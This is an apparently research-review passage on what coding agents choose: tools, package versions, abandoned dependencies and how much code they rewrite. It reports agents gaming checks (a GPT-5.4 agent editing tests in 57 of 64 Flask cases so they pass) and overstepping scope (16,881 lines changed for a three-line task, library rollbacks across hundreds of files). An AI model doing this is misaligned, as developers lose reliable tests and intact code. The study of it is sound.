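The two agents had the same top choice for seven of the 12 kinds, and in six of them that choice was custom code. Overall, Claude chose custom code in 33% of picks and Codex in 28%. These rates are higher than in the February study, but the tasks differ, so the difference doesn't show that agents now write custom code more often.

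The agents differed most over the program that runs a project's JavaScript. Claude recommended Bun, a newer and faster alternative to Node.js, in 19 of 30 answers, and Codex recommended it in four. Codex most often advised staying with Node.js, and in one answer it explained that a major hosting company still labelled its Bun support as a test version. At least one of the prompts asked whether there was "something faster than what we have", which encourages an agent to suggest something new, though Codex was much more cautious than Claude when given the same prompt.

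Anthropic owns Bun, so Claude's preference for it looks suspicious. OpenAI owns Statsig, a feature-flag service that Codex chose in 27% of answers and Claude never chose. Ong points out that this doesn't show that either company steered its model. Differences in training text or in the amount of documentation could have the same effect. Still, Claude's preference for Bun may not reflect a general preference for new tools, since the commercial connection could explain it.

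Armature, another firm that helps toolmakers get agents to pick their products, ran a larger comparison of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), Armature ran 16,893 sessions and published results from 5,292. A language model played the developer, sometimes as a beginner who describes a problem and sometimes as a senior engineer with exact requirements. Another model judged which product the agent had chosen. The agents had to write and run the code, which most of Amplifying's advice questions did not require.

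All three agents chose the same product for the same task in only 42% of cases. Claude Code wrote its own solution in 19% of sessions, compared with about 10% for the other two. Claude and Codex were much closer in Ong's comparison, so the size of this difference seems to depend on the tasks.

The agents also differed in how often they searched the web. Codex did so in 94% of sessions, Cursor in 67% and Claude Code in about 30%, though Claude Code's rate rose towards 80% for newer or less familiar kinds of product. An agent that searches can find a library released after its training ended and check the details of a product's plans. Agents regularly chose a competitor over Mailgun, an email service, after reading that Mailgun's free plan kept data for only one day. In such cases the choice depends on what the agent reads online as well as what the model learned in training.

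Armature found, as Amplifying did, that agents often discuss products they don't choose. PayPal came up in 139 sessions and was chosen in none of them. Some caution is warranted because Armature left out more than two-thirds of its sessions and has a commercial interest in showing that agents' choices matter. Still, the firm had no obvious reason to invent its finding that agents disagree, since it gives toolmakers no simple way to get their products chosen.

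The findings for agents from the second half of 2026 are mostly about whole platforms. Amplifying found that Dots, an OpenAI agent, builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default and avoids outside services. In an October comparison, Amplifying (2026) gave Dots and Meta's Muse the same app to build. Dots published it through OpenAI's hosting, while Muse built apps that ran locally and tried to make them reachable from the internet. When an agent comes with a platform, its maker has already made many of the choices that earlier agents made for themselves.

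Amplifying also put the same questions to the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in English and in Chinese, and their tool choices differed between the two languages. English prompts alone may therefore give an incomplete picture of a model's defaults.

### How a tool can be both popular and new

A model's preferences for popular tools and for new ones could both come from predicting the usual choice for the project at hand. That choice may be a tool that is uncommon among programmers as a whole.

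Suppose a model was trained on 1,000 JavaScript projects (the numbers are invented). Of these, 900 are older and mostly use Jest for testing. The other 100 are recent and use Vite, a tool that prepares code for the browser, and 80 of them test with Vitest, which Vite's developers designed to work with it. Jest is by far the more common choice overall, but Vitest has an 80% share among the projects that use Vite. In a Vite project, a model that picks the tool most often used in similar projects will therefore pick Vitest.

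Amplifying's results partly fit this account. In the February study, Claude chose Vitest in 80% of picks for the React project, which uses Vite, and in 61% for the Next.js project, which doesn't. But it also chose Vitest almost every time for the plain command-line tool, so matching the surrounding tools can't be the only reason. Other kinds of evidence are needed to tell whether training text really causes choices in this way.

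The starter projects may also tilt the results towards newer tools. Next.js is a recent framework, so nearly everything developers have written about starting a Next.js project is recent too, and some of it recommends whatever was fashionable at the time. A model that imitates this writing will seem to prefer new tools, but the same model would seem to prefer established ones when asked for a short Python script, because programmers have been answering such requests with NumPy for well over a decade. Twist and colleagues tested mostly short Python tasks, while Amplifying tested mostly web projects, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the contrast between 2024 and 2026. Running the 525 Python tasks again on current agents would show how much of it the tasks explain.

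"New" is also relative. Drizzle was about four years old when Opus 4.6 chose it every time, which is long enough for a library to gather many users and a lot of documentation. In these studies, agents rarely chose a tool that most web developers would not have heard of. They seem to prefer tools that have recently become standard, which is much safer than trying one released last month.

The results also depend on how researchers label a choice. The most common database choice was Neon in Armature's study, with 66% of picks, and PostgreSQL in Amplifying's. Neon is a young company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, and Amplifying counts a recommendation of PostgreSQL on Neon as a pick for PostgreSQL. The agents in the two studies could therefore be behaving identically, even though one result looks like a preference for a new company and the other like a preference for an old technology.

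This example also suggests that a model can favor new tools for one part of a project and established ones for another. Claude tends to put newer libraries, such as Drizzle, on top of an established database. Replacing a library later means editing code, whereas replacing a database means moving data that a business depends on. That is a reasonable basis for being more conservative about the database, but nobody has shown that the models choose for this reason.

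### When someone has already chosen

An agent's preferences matter less in projects that already have their tools, which is where most real work takes place. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong quotes a copy of Claude Code's system prompt, which includes instructions to copy the project's style, "use existing libraries and utilities, and follow existing patterns", and not to assume that a library is available just because it is well known. Ong found no mention of particular frameworks in this prompt or in the one for Codex.

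An agent told to follow existing patterns has none to follow in an empty project, so it uses its defaults. Starter projects are therefore useful for observing those defaults, but they are a poor guide to what agents do in a company's ten-year-old code.

The rest of the harness can still favour certain products, even if the system prompt doesn't. Codex's standard cloud machine comes with some languages and tools preinstalled and cuts off network access while the agent works. In one of Ong's examples, Codex could not reach the npm registry to install anything. OpenAI's GPT-5 prompting guide suggests a list of frontend tools, including Next.js and Zustand, which developers can copy into their instructions. An agent that chooses Zustand may be doing so because of that list.

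Even a small starter project strongly influences which tools agents choose. In Amplifying's July study, the most common choice changed with the project for 13 of the 20 kinds of tool. Some of these changes are trivial, since a Python project can't use a JavaScript test runner, but others reflect a real choice. When Ong asked for user permissions, Claude and Codex mostly wrote their own code in four of the five projects. In the fifth, which used the Ruby on Rails framework, Codex chose Pundit, an existing library that is the standard choice among Rails developers, in 80% of answers, and Claude chose it in 73%. This is consistent with agents having picked up each community's habits, although Pundit may also just suit Rails unusually well.

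Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had expected agents to push developers towards "boring technology", meaning proven tools with well-known faults. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* (2026), he reports that agents haven't changed his choices and can work with tools they would not have chosen themselves. When he tells an agent to read the help text of a tool he has only just written, it uses the tool successfully. In projects with private or very new libraries, the agent studies the existing code, tries something, runs it and corrects its mistakes.

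Willison is describing his own experience as an expert who writes clear help text and notices when an agent goes wrong. He treats what models recommend as a separate question. His account is compatible with strong defaults, because an agent can prefer Drizzle and still work well with a library it has never seen.

Using an unfamiliar tool may still cost more. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five recent models problems of similar difficulty in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The models had to produce much more text in some languages than in others, and in unfamiliar languages they repeatedly wrote code that did not compile. The study covers languages, not libraries, but the same could apply to a library with few public examples. Developers who pay for each token would then have a financial reason to accept the tool the agent knows, even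 if the agent can use the one they prefer.

Studies of starter projects don't cover the harder case, in which a project has an old tool and the user hasn't said whether to keep it. The question about JavaScript runtimes comes closest, because the projects already ran on Node.js. Claude often suggested replacing Node.js and Codex usually didn't, but the agents were prompted to reconsider the runtime. A user who requests a feature that sends emails in the background hasn't asked the agent to reconsider the project's existing library, Bull. An agent that replaced Bull while carrying out the request would be judging for itself whether the library was still good enough.

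## How do agents treat old versions and projects that look abandoned?

An agent that keeps Bull in the web shop still has to decide which release to use, and may also have to judge whether the project is still maintained. Coding agents often specify old package versions, mostly because they recall a version from training text instead of looking up the current one. Much less is known about how they react to a package that looks abandoned.

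### Old versions in new code

A project lists the packages it depends on in a file called a manifest, usually with a version or a range of versions for each. A declared version is stale if it excludes the latest release. For example, if the latest release of the Python package requests is 2.34.2, a declared version of exactly 2.31.0 is stale, but "2.31.0 or later" is not.

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often agents declare stale versions. The researchers took the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems and used an agent to write a one-line request for each package, such as a request to set up a Python project for heavy matrix computations. None of the 60 requests mentioned a dependency. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each attempted every task three times. The study counted only the runs in which the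 agent declared the package the request was written for. The table shows how many of those runs declared a stale version.

| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
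| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The totals depend heavily on GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests and releases automatically. Its users list ready-made steps and their versions in a settings file, and no install command looks up the latest version for them. Both agents relied on memory every time. For example, they asked for version 4 of the step that fetches a project's code when the latest was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the stale share falls to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. A label such as "v4" also updates to new releases of version 4, so it is less rigid than an exact version.

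In four of the other ecosystems, agents mostly used commands such as "cargo add" or "npm install", which find the latest release and write it into the manifest. In the few Cargo runs that ended up with a stale version, the agent had typed the version itself. The perfect score for npm is based on only 17 runs, because the agents completed most of the npm tasks without the expected package.

The agents differed most on Maven. Opus checked the registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14, mostly for a single framework. In all three runs of one task, DeepSeek wrote version 5.11.4 of the testing library JUnit from memory, when the latest was 6.1.3. DeepSeek's higher stale rate therefore seems to come from checking less often rather than from a preference for old releases. Each model ran in a different harness, which may also have contributed to the difference.

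### How far memory lags

A model can't recall a release that came out after its training text ends, but this explains only part of why models choose old versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The models had to state from memory the version of each package they used. Their choices clustered on a few popular releases that came out 9 to 31 months before each model's training text ended.

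In 37% to 56% of the tasks where a model specified versions, at least one version had a publicly known security hole. In most of these cases, the hole had become public before the model's training text ended. The training text therefore probably mentioned newer releases, but the models still named older ones. One likely reason is that an older release has had more time to accumulate in manifests and tutorials, so it remains the more probable next token. Different models also named the same risky versions.

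Telling the model to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying suitable versions from an outside source helped a lot. This fits the contrast with the agents in YUL, which had no stale Python runs. Those agents could run a command to look up the latest release or write a version range that included it. They were also different models, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the tools.

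### Old by accident and old by choice

In most of the stale runs in YUL, the agent picked a version from memory, so these runs are weak evidence of a preference for stability. In one DeepSeek run, however, the agent looked up the latest release of MySQL Connector/J, which links Java programs to a MySQL database. The latest was 26.7.0, but the agent chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

In that run, DeepSeek might have accepted the latest release, 26.7.0, if its number had looked ordinary. It was the first release under a new numbering scheme, so the jump from 9 to 26 would have made the change look far bigger than it may have been. This was also a single run, so it is weak evidence that DeepSeek deliberately prefers the familiar.

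Agents sometimes choose an old version because newer ones wouldn't work. Both agents chose an old release of a set of Go tools because later ones needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. Another task asked for a project that runs on Java 7, and in most runs both agents chose an old release of the Kotlin language to stay compatible with it. DeepSeek tried successively older releases until the project built. Each task had three runs, so these two tasks could account for up to six of Opus's 12 stale runs outside GitHub Actions.

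An agent can also look up a version and get an outdated answer. DeepSeek twice used a Maven search service with an out-of-date index, so its choice was stale even though it had neither relied on memory nor preferred an old release. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a record of the agent's lookups and their results, as well as the finished manifest.

### A hook that blocks stale versions

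Sharma and colleagues built YUL to keep outdated package versions out of projects. YUL is a hook, a program that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. When the agent tries to save a manifest, YUL looks up the latest release of every package in it. It blocks the save if a version is older than the latest release, if a version range excludes that release, or if the package doesn't exist. It then sends the model the correct version, such as NumPy 2.5.4 in place of 1.26.4, and checks each new attempt the same way. YUL also checks install commands that name a version, but lets through those that don't, because they fetch the latest release anyway.

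A line in the system prompt asking for the latest release would be simpler than a hook, but a model might not follow it. With the hook in place, Opus began with a stale version in 42 of 144 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of those 42 (93%). The figure for DeepSeek was 52 of 54 (96%).

Two of the three Opus failures came from a part of the Rust manifest that YUL doesn't read. In the third, the agent kept an older release for compatibility. Both DeepSeek failures occurred because the model discounted the hook's message. In 11 runs, DeepSeek treated the message as a possible prompt injection, meaning text that an attacker plants to manipulate an agent. Its reasoning in one of those runs included the false claim that "v7 doesn't exist".

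Opus never expressed this suspicion, possibly because of its harness. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, and its system prompt instructs the model to treat hook messages as coming from the user. OpenCode presents the same text as an error from the tool that writes files. An agent may therefore reject a new version because of how the message was presented, rather than because it values stability.

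A run counts as a success if it ended on the latest release, whether or not that was the best choice. All 22 of DeepSeek's stale Maven runs ended on the latest release. Some of these were probably runs of the Java 7 task, in which case the hook overrode a version the agent had chosen for a good reason.

### What agents change in real projects

Two studies looked at dependencies in pull requests from AIDev-Pop, a collection of 33,596 requests by five coding agents in popular GitHub projects. The collection dates from 2025, so the agents are older than those in YUL.

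*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* reports 53,277 dependency changes in these requests, of which 45% added a package, 29.5% removed one and 25.5% changed a version. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known security hole in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for human developers. A patched release was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

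The vulnerable versions chosen by agents were also harder to fix. For 36.8% of them, the nearest patched release had a version number that indicated a breaking change, compared with 12.9% of those chosen by humans. This is consistent with agents recalling versions from several years ago, but the study didn't examine how they chose versions.

Overall, the agents introduced 924 vulnerable versions and fixed 826, while humans introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. But the human requests probably involved a different kind of work. They contained almost ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for the agents', so many may have been routine upgrades, which fix more security holes than adding a feature does.

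*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found far fewer added packages. It analysed 26,760 of the same requests, in four languages. Agents imported a library in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency to the project in only 1.3%. The study counted 2,128 new dependencies in total, while the other study's percentages imply about 24,000.

Twist and Zhang covered fewer requests and languages, but this can't easily account for an elevenfold difference, and neither paper explains it. The lower count includes only nine TypeScript requests out of 7,480, which is surprising for an ecosystem known for its many small packages. Until somebody reconciles the two counts, we can't tell whether agents are reluctant to add packages or add them all the time. Even the lower figure wouldn't prove that agents are cautious, since Twist and Zhang point out that agents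 often have trouble installing packages.

Twist and Zhang found that agents stated a version for 75% of new dependencies and praised this as good practice, because an unstated version can change without warning. An agent that writes an exact version from memory follows this practice, but Sharma and colleagues would count many such lines in a manifest as stale.

The agents' choice of libraries partly matched the habits of each language's community. In Go, they imported the standard library in 12.3% of requests and outside packages in 3.2%, whereas in TypeScript they used outside packages far more often. Twist and Zhang suggest that Go's strong standard library and its norms against heavy dependencies may partly explain this. The agents were also working in existing Go projects, so they may have been following the surrounding code rather than habits from training.

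Neither study shows whether an added package duplicated one the project already had. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* proposes tests for this, but they have not been built yet. In one kind of task, the project already contains a suitable package, and the agent would lose points for adding another or writing the feature itself. By that standard, an agent working on the web shop should keep Bull if Bull is still suitable.

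### Signs that a project is dead

An agent needs more than an up-to-date version number to judge whether a package is still maintained. Bull 4.16.5 is the latest release of Bull, so YUL would accept it as long as nobody publishes another. By contrast, an exact version of BullMQ, which is updated frequently, could become stale within days.

Developers mostly work out for themselves whether a project has been abandoned. Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023), in *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, interviewed 33 developers who had depended on a package that its maintainers abandoned. These developers looked at the dates of the last commit and release, and at whether anyone was answering bug reports and pull requests. Many also noticed an explicit sign, such as a message in the project's README (its introductory page) or GitHub's "archived" label, which marks a project as read-only. Others learned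 from an automatic warning, such as the one npm shows when somebody installs a package that its maintainers have marked as deprecated.

An agent doesn't see all of these signs during its normal work. npm's warning appears in the output of an install command, but the agent has to visit the project's page to find the date of the last commit or an archived label. An agent without internet access can do neither. An agent that keeps an abandoned package may therefore have seen no sign that it was abandoned.

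Signs of abandonment can also mislead. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) counted a package as abandoned if it had no release in 12 months. About 496,000 of npm's 801,000 packages met this definition. According to the paper, this is probably an overcount, because some packages consist of a few lines that their maintainers may consider finished. The same test would count Bull as abandoned, even though its maintainers say they still fix bugs.

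Open bug reports are ambiguous too. *What About Our Bug?* examined 30,340 reports in 500 heavily used npm packages and found that maintainers typically responded to about 70% of them. Some bugs stayed open because of limits in other packages or a library's own standards, rather than neglect. But a project can also look active while nobody does the difficult work. The essay *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes burnt-out maintainers who still merge spelling corrections and routine updates but leave anything that requires a design decision untouched for years.

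### Finished or abandoned?

*Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, by Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, is the largest study of the problem and used a strict test to avoid mistaking finished packages for abandoned ones. It counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers said so, or if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years of none. When the researchers tried allowing as few as three commits a year in the inactive period, they caught too many finished packages that still received occasional fixes. They also excluded 7,124 packages that had never been very active, because they couldn't tell whether these had been abandoned.

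Of the remaining 28,100 widely used packages, 15% became abandoned between 2015 and 2020. These packages had about as many downloads and stars as the rest, so no one could have used popularity to predict which packages would be abandoned.

Of the projects that used a package and were still active after it was abandoned, only 18% ever removed it, after an average of 13.5 months. By comparison, 17% installed an ordinary update and 44% installed a security fix. At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package if its maintainers had announced that they were stopping. The study adjusted for differences between the projects, such as their age and how actively they managed dependencies, but it can't prove that the announcement was the cause.

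These figures cast some doubt on the idea that agents learn to drop quiet projects. If a model learned mainly from what projects did, it would probably leave an abandoned package in place, as most of them did. If it learned mainly from discussions of abandonment, it might treat abandonment as a bigger risk than the typical project does. Several developers in the interviews feared future security holes, but none reported an actual one in an abandoned package. Some said that abandonment had not affected them at all, while one argued that users of an abandoned package always have to prepare for something to break.

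Whether abandonment matters depends on the project that uses the package. In *Designing Abandabot*, Miller, He and colleagues interviewed 22 maintainers and identified four considerations: how deeply the package is built into the project, whether good alternatives exist, how important its function is, and how much pressure it faces to keep up with changes elsewhere. *Designing Abandabot* gives isarray and left-pad, two tiny JavaScript packages, as examples of code that could go without maintenance for a long time. A plugin that has to follow every change in TypeScript would need regular maintenance.

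For the web shop, these considerations conflict, and the date of Bull's last release doesn't resolve them. Bull would send customers' order confirmation emails, so a fault would matter, and it has to keep working as Node.js changes. BullMQ is an obvious alternative. Only one older feature uses Bull so far, so replacing it would be fairly easy now but harder once the emails depend on it too.

### What is known about models' reactions

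No published study appears to have varied a package's last commit date, open bug reports or archived status and recorded whether a coding agent keeps the package. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that the libraries models recommend have a median age of more than seven years. Age is measured from first release, so it doesn't show whether anyone still maintains the library. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) warns that models may suggest deprecated packages, which often still install normally. Sharma and colleagues list a hook that rejects end-of-life packages as future work.

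*Designing Abandabot* comes closest to such a test. Its researchers gave a language model details of a project and one of its packages, and asked whether the package's abandonment would matter. They then compared the answers with the judgments of 124 maintainers. Their measure, macro-F1, averages the model's accuracy on packages that matter and packages that don't, so a model can't score well by calling everything important. For each group, F1 is

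F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's answers for that group that were right, and R is the share of the group that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

The model scored 0.68 against the maintainers' first impressions and 0.84 after they read its reasoning. The higher score may partly reflect people's tendency to agree with an answer they have been shown. The results suggest that a model can judge fairly well whether abandonment would matter when told to assume that a package is abandoned. They don't show whether it would notice signs of abandonment, or act on them, while working on something else. The researchers also warn that a model may pick up an unjustified bias for or against a package from its training data.

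In another experiment, described in *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026) asked an agent running GPT-5.4 to remove the outside packages from Flask one at a time. The agent did this twice, once with Flask's manifests and once without, and listed 64 packages across the two attempts. At first it removed 37 and left the other 27 because it saw no safe way to remove them. After one more instruction in each attempt, it removed those too.

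The agent was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would remove packages by default. Its initial caution about 27 packages may reflect a preference, but the agent dropped that caution as soon as somebody insisted. Excluding 12 packages that disappeared along with another package, the agent most often removed or simplified the feature or development tool that needed the package (17 of 52 cases). In 13 cases it copied the package's code into Flask.

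The tests passed at the end, but the agent had edited them in 57 of the 64 cases and had changed at least one original expectation of how Flask should behave. Copying code can also recreate the problem that removing a dead package is meant to solve, because Flask's developers would have to maintain the copy themselves, even if the original package still had active maintainers.

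## Do agents rewrite more code than the task needs?

The agent that removed Flask's packages rewrote parts of Flask because somebody told it to. An agent that tends to rewrite code would also restructure code the request didn't mention, such as the web shop's older feature. Agents usually change more lines than the developer who solved the same problem, but most of the extra lines are tests and documentation. One study found that older agents restructured code without being asked less often than developers did.

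### Bugs with a known smallest fix

It is hard to judge whether an edit is too large without knowing how small it could have been. For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) therefore planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python functions from BigCodeBench. The smallest fix is to undo the planted bugs, which never changes more than two lines. They define over-editing as a repair that works but changes more than the smallest fix would.

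They measured the excess as

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the buggy code, M is the model's repair and G is the smallest fix. The distance d is the number of tokens somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If a function has 100 tokens, the smallest fix replaces one and the model replaces 20, then E is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The average over 50 model settings was 0.195, so a typical working repair changed about a fifth of the function for no necessary reason.

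One function had an off-by-one error that could be fixed by changing a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, most of them to check and clean the input. The task didn't require this much new code. Among the models that fixed the function in all five attempts, the median number of added lines ranged from two to 60.

Zhu, Lim and Kan also used a language model to help classify the 530 most excessive repairs made by five leading models. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the whole task from scratch instead of repairing the existing solution. The second habit is closer to a preference for rewriting.

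Both habits weaken when the user objects to them. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of correct repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Over-editing is therefore largely what models do when not told otherwise, and training can also reduce it. The wording of the original request, "Fix and complete my function", may have encouraged additions too, since "complete" suggests that something is missing. The functions averaged only ten lines, so a reviewer can check a rewritten one quickly, but an agent working on a whole project could do more damage.

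### Why agents' patches are longer

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, with tests that check whether a patch (a set of code changes) solves each one. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared the successful patches of 28 systems with the developers' patches. The median system made 122% more changes than the developer did. Instructions to keep the patch small hardly helped, and the existing methods they tried for shrinking patches, including prompting, reduced the number of solved problems by 49 to 217. An instruction that works well on a ten-line function may do little for an agent that has to search a whole project for the fault.

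Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, found a similar ratio for newer models and examined what the extra lines were. They analysed 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer's source patch.

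That comparison is unfair to the agents because the source patch leaves out the developer's tests, while the agent's total includes its own. Excluding test files, the ratio fell to 1.09. For code alone, without documentation, settings or comments, it was 0.86, so the typical model changed slightly fewer lines of code than the developers.

The added tests were often useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had patched. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the tests already in those files. A reviewer who counts lines would treat the agents' tests as unnecessary code.

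### Undoing a patch piece by piece

A patch can be short and still contain code that nobody needed. To find such code, Goel and colleagues split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. A patch's necessity is then

NP = needed blocks / all blocks

The paper's example is a date function that crashes on empty input when it should return nothing. Suppose an agent fixes the crash but also adds a type check, leaves in a debugging message and renames a variable. Of these four changes, only the fix makes the test fail when undone, so the patch's necessity is 1/4.

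Real patches contained much less unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of about 11% of the code blocks in agents' patches were unneeded, compared with about 14% in developers' patches (necessity scores of 0.887 and 0.864). Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers did, and only three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left clearly more.

This ranking depends on what counts as needed. Tests miss a lot of behaviour, so the researchers had a language model write small programs that call the changed code in other ways. They then also counted a block as needed if undoing it removed behaviour that the developer's patch also had. By this standard developers scored 0.970 and agents 0.925, and no model scored higher than the developers. But the standard favours developers, because any block of theirs that affects behaviour matches their own patch. When the researchers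 counted every block that changed behaviour as needed, whoever wrote it, agents were slightly ahead again. Current agents may write slightly more or slightly less unnecessary code than people, and these tests can't show which.

On SWE-bench Verified, 89% of the unneeded blocks that the researchers could check changed how the program behaves, for example by raising or hiding an error on inputs close to the reported one. In 45% of cases, the developer's version behaved as if the block weren't there. Linux kernel developers would worry more about these blocks than about a long diff, since somebody's program may rely on the old behaviour.

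Agents rarely leave unneeded code behind by accident. They wrote 83% of it while building their solution and only 4% while debugging. When asked to justify every part of a finished patch and drop whatever they couldn't justify, the models removed only about a third of the unneeded code. They apparently regarded most of it as part of a good fix.

The amount of unneeded code also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the problems, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. In the cases Goel and colleagues checked, running the same model in another harness made almost no difference, as one would expect if the default comes from the model.

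On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five languages, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, although agents and developers again had nearly the same average necessity, at 0.797 and 0.785. Most of the extra edits were code rather than tests.

The study could miss a tendency to rewrite code for two reasons. It covers only successful runs, so it excludes rewrites that broke the project. Its method can also miss unnecessary restructuring that spans several places. For example, if an agent needlessly renames a function and updates the three lines that call it, undoing any one of these four edits breaks the program, so the method counts all four as needed.

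### Restructuring mixed into other work

Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. A tangled refactoring is one mixed into a change made for another purpose, such as a bug fix. An agent that is quick to rewrite code should often make tangled refactorings. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for them directly.

The study used 128 problems from Java projects, all checked by hand to make sure that none was mainly about refactoring. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had attempted each problem in three harnesses. A program called RefactoringMiner then searched the 3,691 usable patches for more than 100 types of refactoring. These models are well behind the current ones, and the results cover only Java.

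Agents refactored less than developers did. The tool found tangled refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the developers', with an average of 0.66 refactorings per patch for agents and 1.75 for developers. Based on the study's counts, agents refactored in about 30% of their patches for problems where the developer had also refactored, and in about 17% of their patches for other problems. Some of their refactoring was therefore probably a sensible part of the solution.

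The agents used 73 types of refactoring and the developers used 46. Tian and colleagues interpret this as greater diversity, but they compared thousands of agent patches with 128 human ones, and a larger sample will turn up more rare types. Only two of the 12 models individually used more types than the developers, even though every model had at least 253 patches. The more informative difference is that agents preferred smaller, more local changes. They most often gave a name to part of a long expression, while developers most often moved a group of lines into a separate method (a function that belongs to a class).

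The harness seemed to matter more here than in the Microsoft study of newer models. Agents refactored in 26% of patches in SWE-agent but only 15% in OpenHands. Both harnesses give the model a lot of freedom, so freedom alone can't explain the difference.

Tian and colleagues suggest that models learned to mix refactoring with fixes by training on developers' commits, which often combine the two. They didn't test this explanation, and their main result doesn't fully fit it, because a model that simply copied developers would refactor about as often as developers do.

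### The 16,881-line case

The study opens with an exception to these averages. An agent changed 16,881 lines in 89 files of an open-source project when the task was to remove three lines of unused code. In another project, a developer had to tell the agent to keep its changes to an absolute minimum when the task was to lengthen a time limit in an unreliable test.

The researchers picked these cases as illustrations from public pull requests, not from the 128 benchmark problems. They show that an agent can rewrite far more code than a small task needs, but not how often this happens. In the benchmark, almost four in five patches contained no refactoring.

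The benchmark's averages leave out two extreme cases, though. OpenHands, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, twice rolled a Java library back to an older version while trying to fix a problem in it, changing 476 files in one patch and 111 in the other. RefactoringMiner wrongly counted the rollbacks as 1,122 refactorings, so Tian and colleagues reasonably excluded them. These were only two cases in 3,693, but a company that gave such an agent thousands of tasks could expect a few, and its developers would care more about catching those than about the average patch.

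### Do tangled refactorings break the build?

Java code can't run until a compiler translates it. Tian and colleagues found that patches with tangled refactoring compiled less often, with an odds ratio of 0.42. If a patch without refactoring had a 50% chance of compiling, a similar patch with refactoring would have a chance of about 30%. The estimate adjusts for the model, the harness, the difficulty of the task and the size of the patch. Refactoring was not clearly linked to whether a patch solved the problem.

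In one failed task, a Java library needed a method that accepted an extra piece of information. The developer kept the existing method and added a second one, much as Eclipse developers do when they want a better interface. An agent changed the existing method instead, and its patch didn't compile because Java still required the original form.

In another case, an agent accidentally overwrote the top of a file with an unrelated test class, and RefactoringMiner recorded the mistake as a moved class. If the data contain many such accidents, the agents' true rate of refactoring is even lower than measured, and the accidents account for part of the link between refactoring and failed compilation.

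The researchers also built RefUntangle, which repairs a patch after the agent has finished. A language model judges whether each refactoring is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. RefUntangle keeps necessary refactorings that are safe, repairs necessary ones that are unsafe, and removes unnecessary ones. The researchers applied it to patches that had failed to solve the problem and contained at least one refactoring the model had judged unnecessary or unsafe. On average across two repair models, the share of patches that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%, and 2.79% passed all the tests after repair.

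That is a useful gain, but it doesn't prove that the refactorings were to blame. The repaired patches were compared with patches that nobody had tried to repair, so part of the improvement may come from a capable model taking a second look. Of the two repair models, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring in 71% of the patches and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%, and no large human check shows which figure is more accurate.

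### Ten requests to refactor

In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who asked coding agents ten times in a row for more refactoring but never said what to change or why. The test set was 50 short Java programs that implement textbook algorithms and ten highly graded student projects. Five models worked on every program, in Codex or Claude Code. Only 454 of the 3,000 rounds ended without an edit.

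The researchers defined six signals of excessive compliance. The first two add up churn, the amount of code that an agent adds, deletes or edits. For round t, they divided the churn by the length of the original program:

f(t) = (lines added + lines deleted + lines edited) / original lines

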